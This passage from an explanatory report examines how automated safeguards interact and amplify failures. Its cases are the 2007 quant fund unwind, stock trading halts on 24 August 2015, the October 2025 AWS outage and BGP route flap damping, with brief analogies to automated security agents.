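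Their explanation, the unwind hypothesis, begins with one or more large funds selling quickly, perhaps to raise cash after losses on mortgage investments. The sales lowered the prices of the shares these funds owned, and their purchases to close short positions raised the prices of the shares they had bet against. Funds with similar portfolios lost money on both kinds of holding, and many cut their own positions, which moved prices further in the same directions.

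Leverage made it hard for funds to keep their positions. After Tuesday and Wednesday, the fund that began with $25 million has about $21 million left. At 8:1, this supports $168 million of positions instead of $200 million. If its lenders hold it to that ratio, it must close about $32 million of positions. Other funds with similar portfolios are making the same calculation at the same time. Khandani and Lo call the decision to cut risk before Thursday's opening "both prudent and, unfortunately, disastrous". By their figures, a fund that kept its positions all week would have lost 1.7 per cent of its starting capital. A fund that halved them on Wednesday evening would have avoided a loss of nearly 6 per cent on Thursday, but it would have missed half of Friday's rebound and ended the week down almost 8 per cent.

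The funds had similar portfolios because they had similar methods. They studied the same historical prices and found the same patterns, and many used the same commercial software to measure risk. The quality of the methods hardly mattered. Khandani and Lo imagine several large funds that buy every share with an odd identification number and sell short every share with an even one. The rule is useless for judging value, but if one fund has to sell in a hurry, all the others lose money. Each real fund also looked safe by itself, because it spread its money over hundreds of shares and had little exposure to the market as a whole.

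On this account, the damage came from funds holding similar positions with borrowed money rather than from computer speed. Managers had three nights to think between Tuesday morning and Friday's rebound, but none of them could see how many other funds held the same positions. The speed of selling did matter, since a slower sale would have moved prices less. In a second paper under the same title, Khandani and Lo (2011) also suggest that high-speed trading firms made things worse by withdrawing. Some hedge funds had become unofficial dealers, ready to buy and sell within minutes, but unlike official dealers they had no duty to stay in the market.

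Most of this account is inference. The share prices and the losses that funds disclosed are facts, but the authors had no access to any fund's trading or borrowing records, and they describe their hypotheses as tentative. Friday's rebound is good evidence of a temporary rush to sell, because bad news about the companies would probably have lowered their prices for longer. The simulated losses on Tuesday and Wednesday were worst among medium-sized companies, which also fits this explanation, because very small companies' shares are hard to trade in bulk and very large companies' shares offered the strategy little profit.

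In the second paper, Khandani and Lo add evidence from actual trading. They ranked about 1,500 companies by five measures that such funds commonly use, including recent price rises and the value of a company's assets relative to its share price. If funds were selling portfolios built on these measures, shares at the top and bottom of the rankings should have traded unusually heavily. In early August the rankings explained over 10 per cent of the differences in trading volume between companies, a figure that had never passed 5 per cent before July. They also used five-minute returns to date two waves of selling, one on the morning of 1 August and a longer one on 6 August.

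Neither paper could establish why the selling began. A lender may have forced one fund to sell, or several managers may have separately decided to borrow less as the mortgage market worsened. If the managers acted separately, the episode began as a common-cause failure and became an interaction cascade only when their sales caused losses that made others sell.

Security teams share methods too, from official advice to lists of known threats, and agents built on the same language model may share its mistakes. Suppose a fault at a company that handles logins for thousands of businesses makes ordinary sessions look stolen. Each business's agent cancels its users' sessions, and millions of people have to log in again within a few minutes. The login service slows down under the load, login attempts fail, and agents that treat a burst of failures as an attack cancel more sessions, even though the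 agents never communicate with each other.

### How a per-share halt works

The halt that interrupted the E-mini's fall in 2010 applied to one contract on one exchange. In June 2010 the SEC approved a trial of halts for individual shares, which trade on many exchanges. The first version stopped trading in a share for five minutes if its price moved 10 per cent within five minutes. Moise (2023), in a presentation for a research centre at the Wharton business school, lists this version's faults: too many halts in large companies' shares, halts set off by mistaken trades, and poor auctions when trading resumed.

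In 2012 the SEC approved its replacement, a system known as limit up-limit down (LULD). The LULD Plan Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026), which the exchanges and an industry regulator submit jointly, describes the current rules. For each share, a central computer calculates a reference price, normally the average of the last five minutes' trades, and sets a price band around it. The band is usually 5 per cent either way for large companies and heavily traded funds, and 10 per cent for most others. If a large company's share has a reference price of $25, nobody may trade it below $23.75 or above $26.25.

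If the lowest offer to sell drops to the edge at $23.75, a 15-second countdown begins. Trading continues if a buyer accepts the offer or the seller withdraws it in that time. Otherwise, trading in the share stops everywhere for five minutes, after which the exchange that lists it normally holds an auction to find a new price. The countdown gives buyers a chance to respond, and in 2025 only 11 per cent of countdowns ended in a halt.

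A halt in a share's trading, like the E-mini's pause in 2010, is meant to give buyers time to return. This assumes they can find out what the share is worth while it is not trading.

### 24 August 2015

Fears about the Chinese economy had been driving share prices down around the world before US markets opened that Monday. Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility* reprints the summary of a later research note on the day by the SEC's staff. At 9:25 a.m. the E-mini reached its limit of 5 per cent below Friday's close and stopped trading until 9:30, so the price share traders usually watch most closely was frozen just before the opening. SPY, the fund that tracks the S&P 500, opened 5.2 per cent down, was 7.8 per cent down by 9:35, and had recovered past its opening price by 9:40.

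Many of the shares in the index were not yet trading on their main exchange. The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) lets people manage the opening on volatile days to match buyers with sellers at a sensible price. It had opened trading in only 38 per cent of its S&P 500 companies by 9:35, and 86 per cent by 9:45. Those shares were trading on other exchanges, but with far fewer offers to buy and sell than usual.

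The trouble was worst in exchange-traded funds, whose shares trade all day like a company's. According to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* (2016), the SEC staff counted 1,278 trading halts, of which 1,058 were in 327 exchange-traded funds and similar products. Four-fifths of exchange-traded products had no halt. Theodore Feight, a financial adviser, told the publication that his clients lost $5.5 million within three minutes of the opening. He had placed stop orders to sell if a price fell by 15 per cent, but prices dropped so quickly that the sales went through about 30 per cent down.

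### Missing prices and repeated halts

An exchange-traded fund normally stays close to the value of its holdings because dealers profit from any gap. If a fund that holds one share worth $40 and another worth $60 trades at $97, a dealer can buy it, sell the two shares short for $100 and keep the difference. But if the second share has stopped trading or has not opened, the dealer cannot sell it short, and a share that was worth $60 on Friday could be worth $45 today. A cautious dealer might therefore offer no more than $85 for the fund. Investors' sell orders then push the fund's price down towards $85, and trading in the fund also halts.

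That second halt takes away another price. Dealers in individual shares use funds to judge where the market is going and to protect themselves against a general fall, so holding the shares becomes riskier when the funds stop trading. The auction that ends a halt depends on offers from the same dealers, and with few buyers it can produce another poor price and another halt. Eric Noll, who ran the brokerage Convergex, told an SEC advisory committee that these dealers often stayed away from the reopening auctions on 24 August, which kept the cycle going (SIFMA's *SEC Investor Advisory Committee meeting* summarises his testimony).

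The auctions had their own safeguard. NYSE Arca, an exchange that lists many such funds, allowed a fund to reopen only within a certain range of its last price. Financial Advisor's *NYSE Arca Rules Partly Responsible For August ETF Rout, SEC Says* reports that SEC staff found this limit slowed the recovery and may have caused more halts. Suppose a fund's holdings are worth $93, but panic selling pushes the fund down to $70, where it halts. If the auction can raise the price by at most 5 per cent, the fund reopens at $73.50. Buyers who know its value soon push it up another 5 per cent, to about $77.20, the top of its new band, and it halts again. It reopens at about $81, rises to $85 and halts a third time before it can reach $93. The first halt interrupted a fall, but the other two kept the price too low for longer. Nadig's (2015) *Key Findings On SEC's Aug. 24 Data Dump* highlights the staff's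 finding that 60 per cent of the actual halts came while prices were rising from their lows.

Missing share prices cannot be the whole explanation. The companies in the Nasdaq-100 index all opened on time, but a large fund that tracks them fell as far below the value of its holdings as a comparable S&P 500 fund did. Only 220 halts occurred outside the funds, so late openings must have hidden more prices at the start than halts in individual shares did. In *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, Gerig and Murphy attribute the funds' halts to a surge in trading and a withdrawal of liquidity. They found that funds whose prices usually moved closely with the S&P 500 were more likely to halt. So heavy selling by investors who wanted to get out of the market probably started the trouble, while missing prices and repeated halts made it harder to stop.

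The late openings also interfered with the market-wide halt, which stops all US share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls by 7 per cent. The official index uses the latest price from each company's main exchange, so a company that had not opened still counted at Friday's closing price. If half of an index by value has fallen 8 per cent and the other half still carries old prices, the published fall is only 4 per cent. On 24 August the index showed a fall of 5.2 per cent at worst, although the staff calculated from live trades that its shares had fallen by about 8 per cent. A careful opening procedure had therefore probably prevented the market-wide halt, though nobody had decided that it should, and it is unclear whether the halt would have helped.

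A third safeguard may also have interfered. Once a share has fallen far enough, this rule restricts short sales to prices above the best current bid. The staff counted more than 2,000 securities in which it took effect that day, the second-largest number since the rule began in 2011. In principle, it hinders dealers who want to buy an underpriced fund and sell its holdings short, but Nadig did not think it had contributed.

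The fund industry was quick to blame the exchanges, and had an interest in doing so. ICI, its trade association, argued that the halts had worked but that reopening failed because each exchange had its own rules for restarting trading. WisdomTree's *ETFs reflecting on August 24 one year on*, from a company that issues ETFs, goes further and blames the number and frequency of halts for adding to the confusion. The staff's findings on the price limits at NYSE Arca support ICI's narrower complaint about reopening. They do not show that investors would have done better without halts, and in 2010, when individual shares had none, some trades went through at a cent.

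### Making the brakes work together

The exchanges changed the halts in two main ways. Since July 2016, if a security has no trade in its opening auction, they have used the previous day's closing price as its first reference price of the day. Previously they used the midpoint between the best bid and the best offer, which could be unrealistic. If a share closed at $50 and opened with a cautious bid of $30 and an offer of $52, the midpoint was $41, and a 5 per cent band would have ruled out any trade above $43.05. Trading could then halt because buyers were willing to pay the share's normal price. SEC economists cite an analysis by the exchanges which found that most halts occurred in securities without an opening trade. The closing price is a better reference on most mornings, but it could still be wrong on a morning like 24 August. A share worth 8 per cent less than at Friday's close would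 start the day outside its band.

Under the second change, which the SEC approved in January 2017, other exchanges must normally wait to resume trading a share until its main exchange has reopened it, as Markets Media explains. Buyers and sellers therefore meet in one auction instead of scattering across several markets that may restart at different prices.

The halts are now routine, with 10,763 in 2025, or about 43 a day. The morning of 24 August 2015 had about as many halts as six weeks of trading in 2025. The LULD Plan Operating Committee sees no need to adjust the price bands, though it plans to add bands for overnight trading. The yearly total is weak evidence about a morning like that one, because most halts in 2025 were in the shares of smaller companies, and a single halt in one of those rarely leaves anyone else without a price they need.

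Security teams also design their safeguards one at a time. A company might set its agent to isolate any server that stops sending activity logs, since intruders often switch logging off. The supplier that collects the logs might have its own agent cut off any customer whose data suddenly looks abnormal. Each rule is reasonable on its own. But if the supplier cuts the company off by mistake, every server appears to have stopped sending logs, and the company's agent starts isolating healthy machines. Reconnecting them one by one produces bursts of delayed data, which the supplier's agent may again treat as abnormal. A limit on how many machines the agent can isolate in an hour would contain the damage, but a similar limit on reconnections would slow the repair, as the price limits did at NYSE Arca. Stock exchanges share a rulebook and a regulator, so they could settle which of them reopens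 first. The company and its supplier would have to agree on the order themselves, preferably in advance.

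## October 2025: recovery automation at Amazon's cloud

Safeguards can work against one another even when a single company designs and runs them all. A database fault at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, set off about fourteen and a half hours of disruption in its Northern Virginia region on 19 and 20 October 2025. Heise's *AWS Outage* reports that the outage interrupted Amazon's streaming services and crippled the messaging app Signal for hours. The original fault lasted less than three hours, and much of the remaining disruption came from programs that normally keep the cloud running or repair it.

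Signal failed because it depended on AWS, not because its software reacted to another organisation's software, so between organisations this was a common-cause failure. The interactions took place inside AWS. The main source for them is AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*. In it, AWS is open about how its own automation made things worse, but outsiders cannot check the account against the company's records. All times are Pacific.

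| What went wrong | When | What ended it |
|---|---|---|
| The database had no internet address | 11:48 p.m. to 2:40 a.m. | Engineers restored the record by hand |
| The manager of physical machines could not keep up | 2:25 to 5:28 a.m. | Engineers limited new work and restarted parts of the manager |
| New servers waited for network settings | 5:28 to 10:36 a.m. | Engineers reduced the load and the backlog cleared |
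| Load balancers removed healthy machines | 5:30 to 9:36 a.m. | Engineers switched off automatic failover |

People had to step in at every stage. Constellation Research concluded in *AWS delivers outage post mortem* (2025) that automation had caused the outage and made recovery harder, and asked what would happen when AI agents amplified such problems. The programs AWS described followed fixed procedures, so the case is evidence about automated responders in general, not about language models.

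### An empty address record

DNS converts a service's name into the numerical addresses computers use to connect to it. The database, DynamoDB, spreads its traffic over hundreds of load balancers, which share out requests among servers, and its DNS records change constantly. A program called the Planner regularly writes a plan that lists the load balancers and how much traffic each should get. Three copies of a second program, the Enactor, run in separate groups of data centres, so that one can carry on if the others fail. Each installs the Planner's plans, and after installing one, it runs a clean-up job that deletes much older plans.

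An Enactor checks only once, before it starts, that its plan is newer than the one already in use. Suppose Enactor A begins installing plan 110, passes the check and is then delayed. Meanwhile, Enactor B installs plan 145 and starts its clean-up. When A resumes, it replaces plan 145 with plan 110 because its check is out of date. B's clean-up then deletes plan 110 as far too old, even though it is now the live plan, which leaves DynamoDB without any address.

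Kazuya's *AWS re:Invent 2025*, an automatic transcript of a talk by Craig Howard of the DynamoDB team, explains the delay. Only one Enactor at a time can change a record, and the others wait and try again. That night the same Enactor failed to get its turn several times in a row and fell much further behind than the engineers had ever considered.

Demirbas (2025), in *TLA+ Modeling of AWS outage DNS race condition*, reproduced the fault in a formal model, which lets a computer search the possible orders of events. The fault appeared only when Demirbas split an Enactor's work into receiving a plan, applying it and cleaning up, instead of modeling it as one uninterrupted step.

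Each program was doing its assigned job, but the system was not quite working as designed. Howard said AWS's modelling after the outage had found the original design correct. The code had drifted from it in small details over the years. This was a programming error, but it did no harm until two Enactors happened to act in a particular order. Howard thought ordinary tests might run a million times without producing that order.

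The next plan should have quickly repaired the damage. But whenever an Enactor installed a plan, it also updated a second record, meant to help with recovery, that pointed to the previous plan so operators could go back to it. The code could not handle a previous plan that no longer existed, so every new installation failed. Many of the engineers' repair tools also relied on the Enactor, and the alarm that pointed to the cause was lost among hundreds of others. Engineers identified the DNS problem at 12:38 a.m. and had restored the records by 2:25.

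According to Howard, most of the new plans that night dealt with non-urgent changes in capacity or traffic. With fewer plans, the slow Enactor would not have fallen so many versions behind, and the fault would have stayed hidden. AWS switched off this automation worldwide, fixed it, and had it running again everywhere by 28 October.

### Retries that expired in the queue

Some systems that depended on the address did not recover when it was restored. AWS rents out virtual servers, which run on physical machines controlled by a management program. The program checks in with each machine every few minutes to renew a lease, a temporary record that it controls the machine. AWS cannot start new virtual servers on a machine without a lease. The check-ins depended on DynamoDB, so leases expired throughout the night, but virtual servers that were already running kept running.

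When DynamoDB came back, the manager tried to renew leases across the whole region. It had so many machines to process that attempts timed out before it could finish them, and it queued new attempts. AWS says the manager entered "congestive collapse" and made no progress.

A simplified example shows how a program can work constantly without making progress. Suppose the manager can process 1,000 attempts a minute, each attempt expires after five minutes, and 20,000 machines need leases at once. In the first five minutes, it renews 5,000 leases. The other 15,000 attempts expire, and 15,000 new ones join the queue behind them. If the manager processes the expired attempts first, it takes another fifteen minutes to reach the new ones, which have also expired by then. The 5,000 renewed leases soon need renewing again, and those renewals go to the back of the queue.

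AWS had no established procedure for this situation. At 4:14 a.m. engineers restricted incoming work and began restarting some of the computers that ran the manager, which emptied their queues. By 5:28 every machine had a lease again.

Researchers call an outage of this kind a metastable failure. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) defines it as "a self-sustaining congestive collapse" in which a system degrades under a temporary stress and does not recover when the stress ends. The stress triggers the failure, and a feedback loop, often made up of retries, keeps it going. *Metastable failures in distributed systems* (Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues, 2021) proposed a general framework for these failures. Marc Brooker, an AWS engineer, objected on Marc's Blog (2021) that the paper overstated its novelty, because specialists in control systems and other fields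 already knew such problems well.

In *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (2022), Huang, Magnusson and colleagues deliberately produced such a failure. They set up a database on three servers and had a client send it about 6,200 requests a second. The client waited up to three seconds for each answer and retried up to four times. The researchers then briefly cut the main server's processing power. The whole test lasted 500 seconds.

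| Cut in processing power | Duration | Requests per second | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 78% | 10 seconds | 6,200 | Recovered |
| 80% | 10 seconds | 6,200 | Never recovered |
| 80% | 9 seconds | 6,200 | Recovered |
| 80% | 10 seconds | 4,200 | Recovered |

In the run that failed, the server regained its full processing power after ten seconds, but by then retries had pushed the load to about 20,000 requests a second. The server completed only about 600 a second, a tenth of its normal output. A difference of one second, or of two percentage points of processing power, was enough to turn a brief slowdown into an outage that would not end by itself.

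Huang and colleagues also worked out when a system is safe from this. Let *L* be its normal load and *C* its normal capacity. If overload can multiply the load by at most *w*ₗ and divide the capacity by at most *w*꜀, the system always recovers when *L* is less than *C* / (*w*ₗ × *w*꜀). If each request can be retried twice, the load can triple, so a server whose capacity does not shrink is safe below a third of its capacity. Few companies would pay for that much idle equipment. Operators knowingly run closer to full capacity because it is efficient, and they can only guess how high the load can safely go.

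The size of the queue also matters. Isaacs and colleagues simulated a server that could handle ten requests a second and normally received five. They raised the load to fifteen a second for ten minutes, then returned it to five. The server stayed stuck for the remaining half hour of the simulation if its queue had room for 150 requests, but recovered if there was room for only 35. Clients waited five seconds before retrying. A full queue of 150 takes fifteen seconds to clear, so the server was processing requests that clients had already given up on. A full queue of 35 clears in three and a half seconds, which is within the clients' five-second wait.

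Huang and colleagues found 22 metastable failures at 11 organisations in public incident reports, and attributed at least four of AWS's fifteen major outages in the previous decade to such failures. Retries sustained more than half of the failures they studied. Aleksey Charapko, who worked on both the 2021 and 2022 papers, said three days after the October outage that he would not be surprised if it was at least partly metastable (Payette, 2025, *A UNH Expert Weighs In on the Amazon Web Services Outage*). AWS's later account supports him on the leases, because the collapse began when DynamoDB returned and ended only after engineers intervened, though nobody can tell whether the manager would eventually have recovered without them.

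### Health checks that removed healthy machines

AWS's load balancers came closest to the chain reaction that writers on automated defence describe. They depend on a separate program, the health checker, which regularly tests the machines that receive traffic and, if one fails, removes it from the DNS records. Normally this protects customers from broken machines.

AWS could start virtual servers again from 5:28 a.m., but other machines cannot reach a new server until its network settings arrive, and hours of delayed changes had piled up in the program that delivers those settings. The health checker brought new servers into service before their settings had arrived, and some of its tests then failed on machines that were working normally. The checker removed these machines, restored them when the next test succeeded, and later removed some of them again, a pattern engineers call flapping.

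The constant changes gave the checker more work, and its checks began to run late. The delays triggered a larger safeguard, automatic failover between availability zones, the separate groups of data centres within a region. The failover stops sending traffic to a zone that appears to have failed, so a load balancer that used several zones could lose a large part of its capacity at once. Suppose an application runs in three zones that can each handle 40,000 requests a minute, and customers send 90,000. Without one zone, the application can handle only 80,000, so 10,000 requests a minute fail even though every server works.

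So the failover responded to the checker's slowness as if the servers had failed. After the first failed tests, this sequence could continue without a faulty machine. The checker's removals and restorations overloaded it, which led a second responder to remove far more. That is an interaction cascade, but less clearly a closed loop. Removing capacity could have overloaded the remaining servers and made them fail their own tests, but AWS does not say this happened. The shortage of network settings that caused the first false alarms also lasted until 10:36, an hour after engineers stopped the failover, so the lease problem is a better example of a failure that outlived its trigger.

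The false alarms also triggered other automation. From 7:04 a.m., failed health checks led to the shutdown of servers behind Lambda, a service that runs customers' programs on request, while AWS still had trouble starting new servers. Redshift, a service for analysing data, had a similar problem without the false alarms. When the login credentials on its machines expired, its automation tried to replace the machines, but the replacements could not start. AWS finished repairing the affected Redshift systems at 4:05 a.m. on 21 October, almost fourteen hours after the official end of the event. Shutting down a doubtful server is reasonable in a cloud because a new one is usually available within minutes, but that morning each shutdown removed capacity that AWS could not readily replace.

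An earlier fault at AWS's customer support site was even more like a mistaken security block. The site moved to another region as designed. It also used a program that held information about customers' accounts, and the designers had arranged for the site to keep working if requests to this program failed. But the program returned invalid information instead of failing, and the site locked out legitimate customers, who could not report problems until 2:40 a.m.

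### Stopping the failover

AWS's monitoring detected the load balancer problem at 6:52 a.m. Engineers switched off the automatic failover at 9:36, which returned the healthy machines to service and ended the connection errors. They switched it on again at 2:09 p.m. If a zone had really failed during the more than four and a half hours in between, traffic could have kept flowing to it. The engineers accepted this risk because the failover was doing more harm than the failures it guarded against.

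AWS could observe every program involved and turn any of them off, but it still took two and three-quarter hours to get from detection to the decisive step. The case does not show how long unconnected companies would need without that access. It is also not an example of one organisation's defences mistaking another's recovery for an attack.

AWS said it was adding a "velocity control mechanism" to limit how much capacity a single load balancer can remove when failed health checks cause a failover. If the limit were a fifth of capacity, the application in the three-zone example would keep at least 96,000 of its 120,000 requests a minute of capacity, enough for the 90,000 it receives. The limit would also keep some traffic going to broken machines when a whole zone really fails. Because it doesn't apply to restoring capacity, it should not slow a recovery as the price limits at NYSE Arca did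 in 2015. But many load balancers could each stay within their own limit and still remove a lot of capacity in total.

### Removing quickly and restoring slowly

A similar failure at a large gaming platform suggests another remedy. *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues, 2026) examines an incident in which the platform's cluster manager, a program that keeps enough servers active, could not restore the number it needed. The servers sent regular signals, called heartbeats, to show that they were working. After some servers crashed, the others took on their load and became too busy to send heartbeats on time. The manager put these servers to sleep and woke idle ones to replace them. Sleeping took effect almost at once, but waking took much longer, so the old servers were asleep before the new ones were ready. The new servers were then overloaded and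 missed their heartbeats too. The number of active servers kept rising and falling even after the crashed machines had recovered.

Both sides were trying to stabilise the system. Farahbakhsh and colleagues argue that metastable failures in general begin with components that would each settle down alone but disturb one another when connected. They also note that these failures do not always involve a growing overload, so an operator who monitors only traffic and delays could miss one that appears as a fluctuating number of servers.

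Differences in speed cause problems in simpler systems too. *RetryGuard* (2025) describes a test with two AWS services, in which Lambda adapted to a change in demand almost immediately but DynamoDB adjusted its capacity only gradually. DynamoDB rejected some requests, Lambda retried them, and DynamoDB took nearly twenty minutes to settle. It also added more capacity than necessary, which raised its cost by about 20 per cent.

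Farahbakhsh and colleagues designed a cluster manager that wakes a replacement before it puts a suspect server to sleep. It delays the sleep command for longer than the time a server takes to wake plus the time limit for a heartbeat. If waking takes 60 seconds and the manager allows 10 seconds for a heartbeat, it waits more than 70 seconds. They proved that, under their assumptions, the system then always recovers from a temporary shock, even if the designer does not know that busy servers miss heartbeats.

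Waiting does little harm when the suspect server is just slow. A security agent can less safely wait, because if the alarm is real, an intruder can use those 70 seconds to copy data or move to another machine. An agent could still start a replacement before isolating the server when the evidence is weak and the server is important, and isolate it immediately when the evidence is strong. That depends on the agent judging its evidence well, and AWS's failover could not distinguish a failed zone from a late health check.

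## Internet routing: protective rules run by thousands of separate networks

AWS's engineers could switch off the harmful failover, but nobody has that power over internet routing. *BGP Beacons, Network Tomography, and Bayesian Computation to Locate Route Flap Damping* (Gray, Mosig and colleagues, 2020) notes that the internet consists of more than 70,000 networks run by almost as many organisations. Their routers, the machines that pass traffic between networks, follow protective rules that take effect in seconds without human approval. Two of these rules have cut off healthy routes at organisations that had no part in the original fault.

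### How networks announce routes

Networks use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to tell one another which addresses they can reach. A university, for example, announces its block of addresses, or prefix, to neighbouring networks. Each neighbour adds its own number to the announcement and passes it on, so a distant router receives the full list of networks the traffic would cross. A router often receives several routes to the same prefix. It stores them all but uses and announces only its preferred one, often the shortest.

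When a route fails, the network withdraws it. Routers that relied on it switch to another stored route, if they have one, and announce the change. Otherwise, they withdraw the prefix too. Neighbouring routers exchange these messages over a lasting connection called a session. If the session closes, each router discards every route it learned from the other.

BGP messages don't give the reason for a change, so a router that receives a withdrawal cannot tell whether somebody cut a cable or another router, several networks away, applied a safety rule.

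### A penalty for unstable routes

In the early 1990s, a faulty line could make a prefix (a block of internet addresses) flap, or repeatedly go in and out of reach, and every router with a full list of routes had to process each change. According to *RIPE Routing Working Group Recommendations on Route Flap Damping* (Bush, Pelsser and colleagues, 2013), this load could make routers crash repeatedly. Engineers developed route flap damping in 1993 to defend against these spreading failures. A router that uses it ignores any route that changes too often.

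The router keeps a penalty score for each prefix from each neighbour. Every change adds points, and the score halves every 15 minutes under the usual settings. The router stops using the route when the score passes an upper threshold and starts using it again when the score falls below a lower one. *Route Flap Damping Exacerbates Internet Routing Convergence* (Mao, Govindan and colleagues, 2002) lists the default settings of the two main router makers.

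| Setting | Cisco | Juniper |
|---|---|---|
| Points for a withdrawal | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Points when a withdrawn route returns | 0 | 1,000 |
| Points for a switch to a different route | 500 | 500 |
| Score above which the router ignores the route | 2,000 | 3,000 |
| Score below which it uses the route again | 750 | 750 |
| Longest time it can ignore the route | 60 minutes | 60 minutes |

Suppose a faulty line causes three withdrawals of a route, two minutes apart. A Cisco router adds 1,000 points to the route's score at each withdrawal, and the score decays in between. It falls to 912 before the second withdrawal raises it to 1,912, then to 1,743 before the third raises it to 2,743. The router then ignores the route until the score falls to 750, about 28 minutes later.

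### How one withdrawal becomes several

Mao and colleagues showed that damping can also suppress a route that fails only once. In their example, five networks all connect to one another, and network 1 provides the only link to a destination. A sixth network, X, connects only to network 5. Network 1 then withdraws its route to the destination.

Network 5 still has stored routes through networks 2, 3 and 4. All of them depend on the failed link, but network 5 has not received that information, so it tries one and announces it to X. The other networks do the same, and their announcements rule out some of the alternatives and add new ones. Routers normally wait 30 seconds between announcements about the same prefix, so the search takes about a minute. With Cisco's settings, X's score rises as follows.

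| Time | Message from network 5 to X | Points | X's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | New route through 2 and 1 | 500 | 500 |
| 30 seconds | New route through 2, 3 and 1 | 500 | 989 |
| 60 seconds | New route through 3, 4, 2 and 1 | 500 | 1,466 |
| Just after 60 seconds | Withdrawal | 1,000 | 2,466 |

If network 1 repairs its link after two minutes, networks 2 to 5 can use it at once. X has no other route, but it ignores the repaired one for roughly another 25 minutes. The outage therefore lasts longest at X, which has no direct connection to network 1.

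The researchers simulated the same arrangement with up to 20 networks. Network 1 withdrew its route and announced it again 500 seconds later. Without damping, every attached network had a working route within 30 seconds of the second announcement. With damping, the delay grew with the number of networks until it reached the one-hour limit. In an arrangement where only one network connected to all the others, however, the delay peaked at seven networks and almost vanished beyond twelve. In a simulated fragment of the real internet, false suppression occurred in 11 of 50 runs and raised the average delay from under two seconds to about four minutes.

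These delays are all simulated, but Mao and colleagues confirmed the effect on a small test network of real Cisco and Juniper routers. In *Route flap damping*, Bush, Griffin and Mao (2002) added evidence from the live internet by announcing and withdrawing test prefixes on a schedule. After a single withdrawal on 10 August 2002, one distant observation point received seven messages in under five minutes. With Cisco's settings, these messages would have raised the score to 3,694, nearly twice the threshold.

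This is an interaction cascade between organisations. X ignored the route only because its neighbours searched for alternatives, and every router followed a sensible rule. The chain may also continue, because a router that suppresses a route withdraws it from its own neighbours, which raises their scores for it. But damping ends on its own, since scores decay and no suppression lasts more than an hour unless the route keeps changing. A security block without an expiry time would last until somebody removed it.

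### One bad message, many closed sessions

The other rule, in the original BGP standard, required a router that received a malformed message to close the session, presumably because a neighbour that sends one faulty message may have sent others. A session with a large provider can carry routes to the whole internet, about a million prefixes by May 2025, and closing it discards all of them because of a fault in one.

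The closed session could also be a long way from the fault. BGP messages carry attributes, which describe a route. Routers pass on some kinds of attribute even if they do not recognise them, so that networks can introduce new features without waiting for everyone to upgrade. APNIC's *Notes from NANOG 89* (2023) explains that a malformed attribute can cross many routers this way before it reaches one that recognises it. That router then closes its session with a neighbour that only passed the message on. By then, other routers may have sent copies in many directions, and each copy can close another session.

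On 27 August 2010, the RIPE NCC, which allocates internet addresses in Europe and the Middle East, ran an experiment with researchers at Duke University to test a more secure design for BGP. According to Romijn's *RIPE NCC and Duke University BGP Experiment*, the RIPE NCC announced one prefix with a new attribute that complied with the standard. Some Cisco routers had a bug that corrupted the attribute before they passed it on. Their neighbours detected the corruption and closed their sessions with those routers. Cisco's security advisory, quoted in Yann's *Research experiment disrupts Internet, for some*, described these closures as correct under the standard.

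Routes changed at up to 20 times the usual rate. At the peak, 1.4 per cent of all prefixes, or almost 4,500, were changing more than 100 times in five minutes. About 0.5 per cent of prefixes became completely unreachable, on top of the usual number. The announcement lasted 27 minutes, and most prefixes returned to normal about 20 minutes after it ended. The RIPE NCC had first checked the announcement for errors by sending it through a second copy of its own routing software, but that test could not have found the bug, which was in other organisations' routers.

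By 20 May 2025 a revised standard had replaced most session closures with milder responses, but a routing message with a malformed attribute still caused some routers to close their sessions that day. *BGP handling bug causes widespread internet routing instability* (benjojo, 2025) reconstructs the incident from the archive of bgp.tools, a monitoring service. The attribute was one that networks normally use only internally, and it contained nothing but zeros. A carrier along the way had probably added it. Routers running Juniper's software passed it on, while routers running Arista's closed their sessions. Many carriers use Juniper equipment, so their customers with Arista routers lost connections, probably for up to ten minutes. Internet exchanges, where many networks connect, spread the message further through shared servers that relay routes among members.

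By benjojo's count, around 100 networks had problems, and messages reaching bgp.tools rose from 20,000–30,000 a second to more than 150,000. One operator in Simon Lockhart's thread *BGP malformed update/attribute list* (2025) reported losing 11 of 12 sessions with three providers in Virginia. Companies pay for several providers so that one failure does not disconnect them, but this message arrived through more than one provider. Other routers handled it without trouble. In the same thread, Shunwan (2025) quotes a log from a router that received six malformed messages, discarded six attributes and closed no sessions.

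Most of these closures were a common-cause failure, even though the cause travelled from network to network. If one Arista router had been switched off, the others would still have closed their sessions, because closing a session does not create another malformed message. The networks interacted afterwards, when each closure removed healthy routes and other networks had to look for replacements. This second stage produced many messages but faded within minutes, and the roughly 100 networks affected were a tiny share of the total.

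The damage was possible because some routers forwarded the message while others rejected it and closed the session. The message would have stopped at the first neighbour if every router had rejected it, and no sessions would have closed if none had. Security products from different makers could cause similar damage if one tool forwards a file or an alert that another treats as grounds for cutting off the sender.

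### Higher thresholds and smaller reactions

Operators first responded to the research by giving up damping. In 2001 RIPE, a forum of network operators, had recommended common settings so that every network would treat an unstable route alike. *RIPE Routing Working Group Recommendations On Route-flap Damping* (Smith and Panigl, 2006) withdrew that advice and recommended against damping altogether. It cited Mao and colleagues, and measurements in which a single route withdrawal had produced 41 events a few networks away. Routers had also become fast enough to handle most flapping.

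But a few prefixes still flapped constantly. In *Route Flap Damping Made Usable*, Pelsser, Maennel and colleagues looked for a threshold that would suppress them and spare the rest. They modified a router on the live internet to record penalty scores without suppressing anything, and collected the scores for a week in autumn 2010. They found that 3 per cent of prefixes accounted for 36 per cent of the messages.

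| Threshold | Readings at or above it | Estimated reduction in messages |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 (Cisco's default) | 14% | 47% |
| 4,000 | 4.2% | 26% |
| 6,000 | 2.1% | 19% |
| 12,000 | 0.63% | 11% |
| 18,000 | 0.32% | 8% |

In 2013 Bush and colleagues recommended a threshold of at least 6,000, which would have spared the test prefix that reached 3,694 in 2002. It would probably not spare a route whose withdrawal produced 41 events in quick succession, since even at 500 points each they would total about 20,000. A higher threshold makes false alarms rarer, but it does not help a router distinguish a faulty line from neighbouring routers' search for alternative routes.

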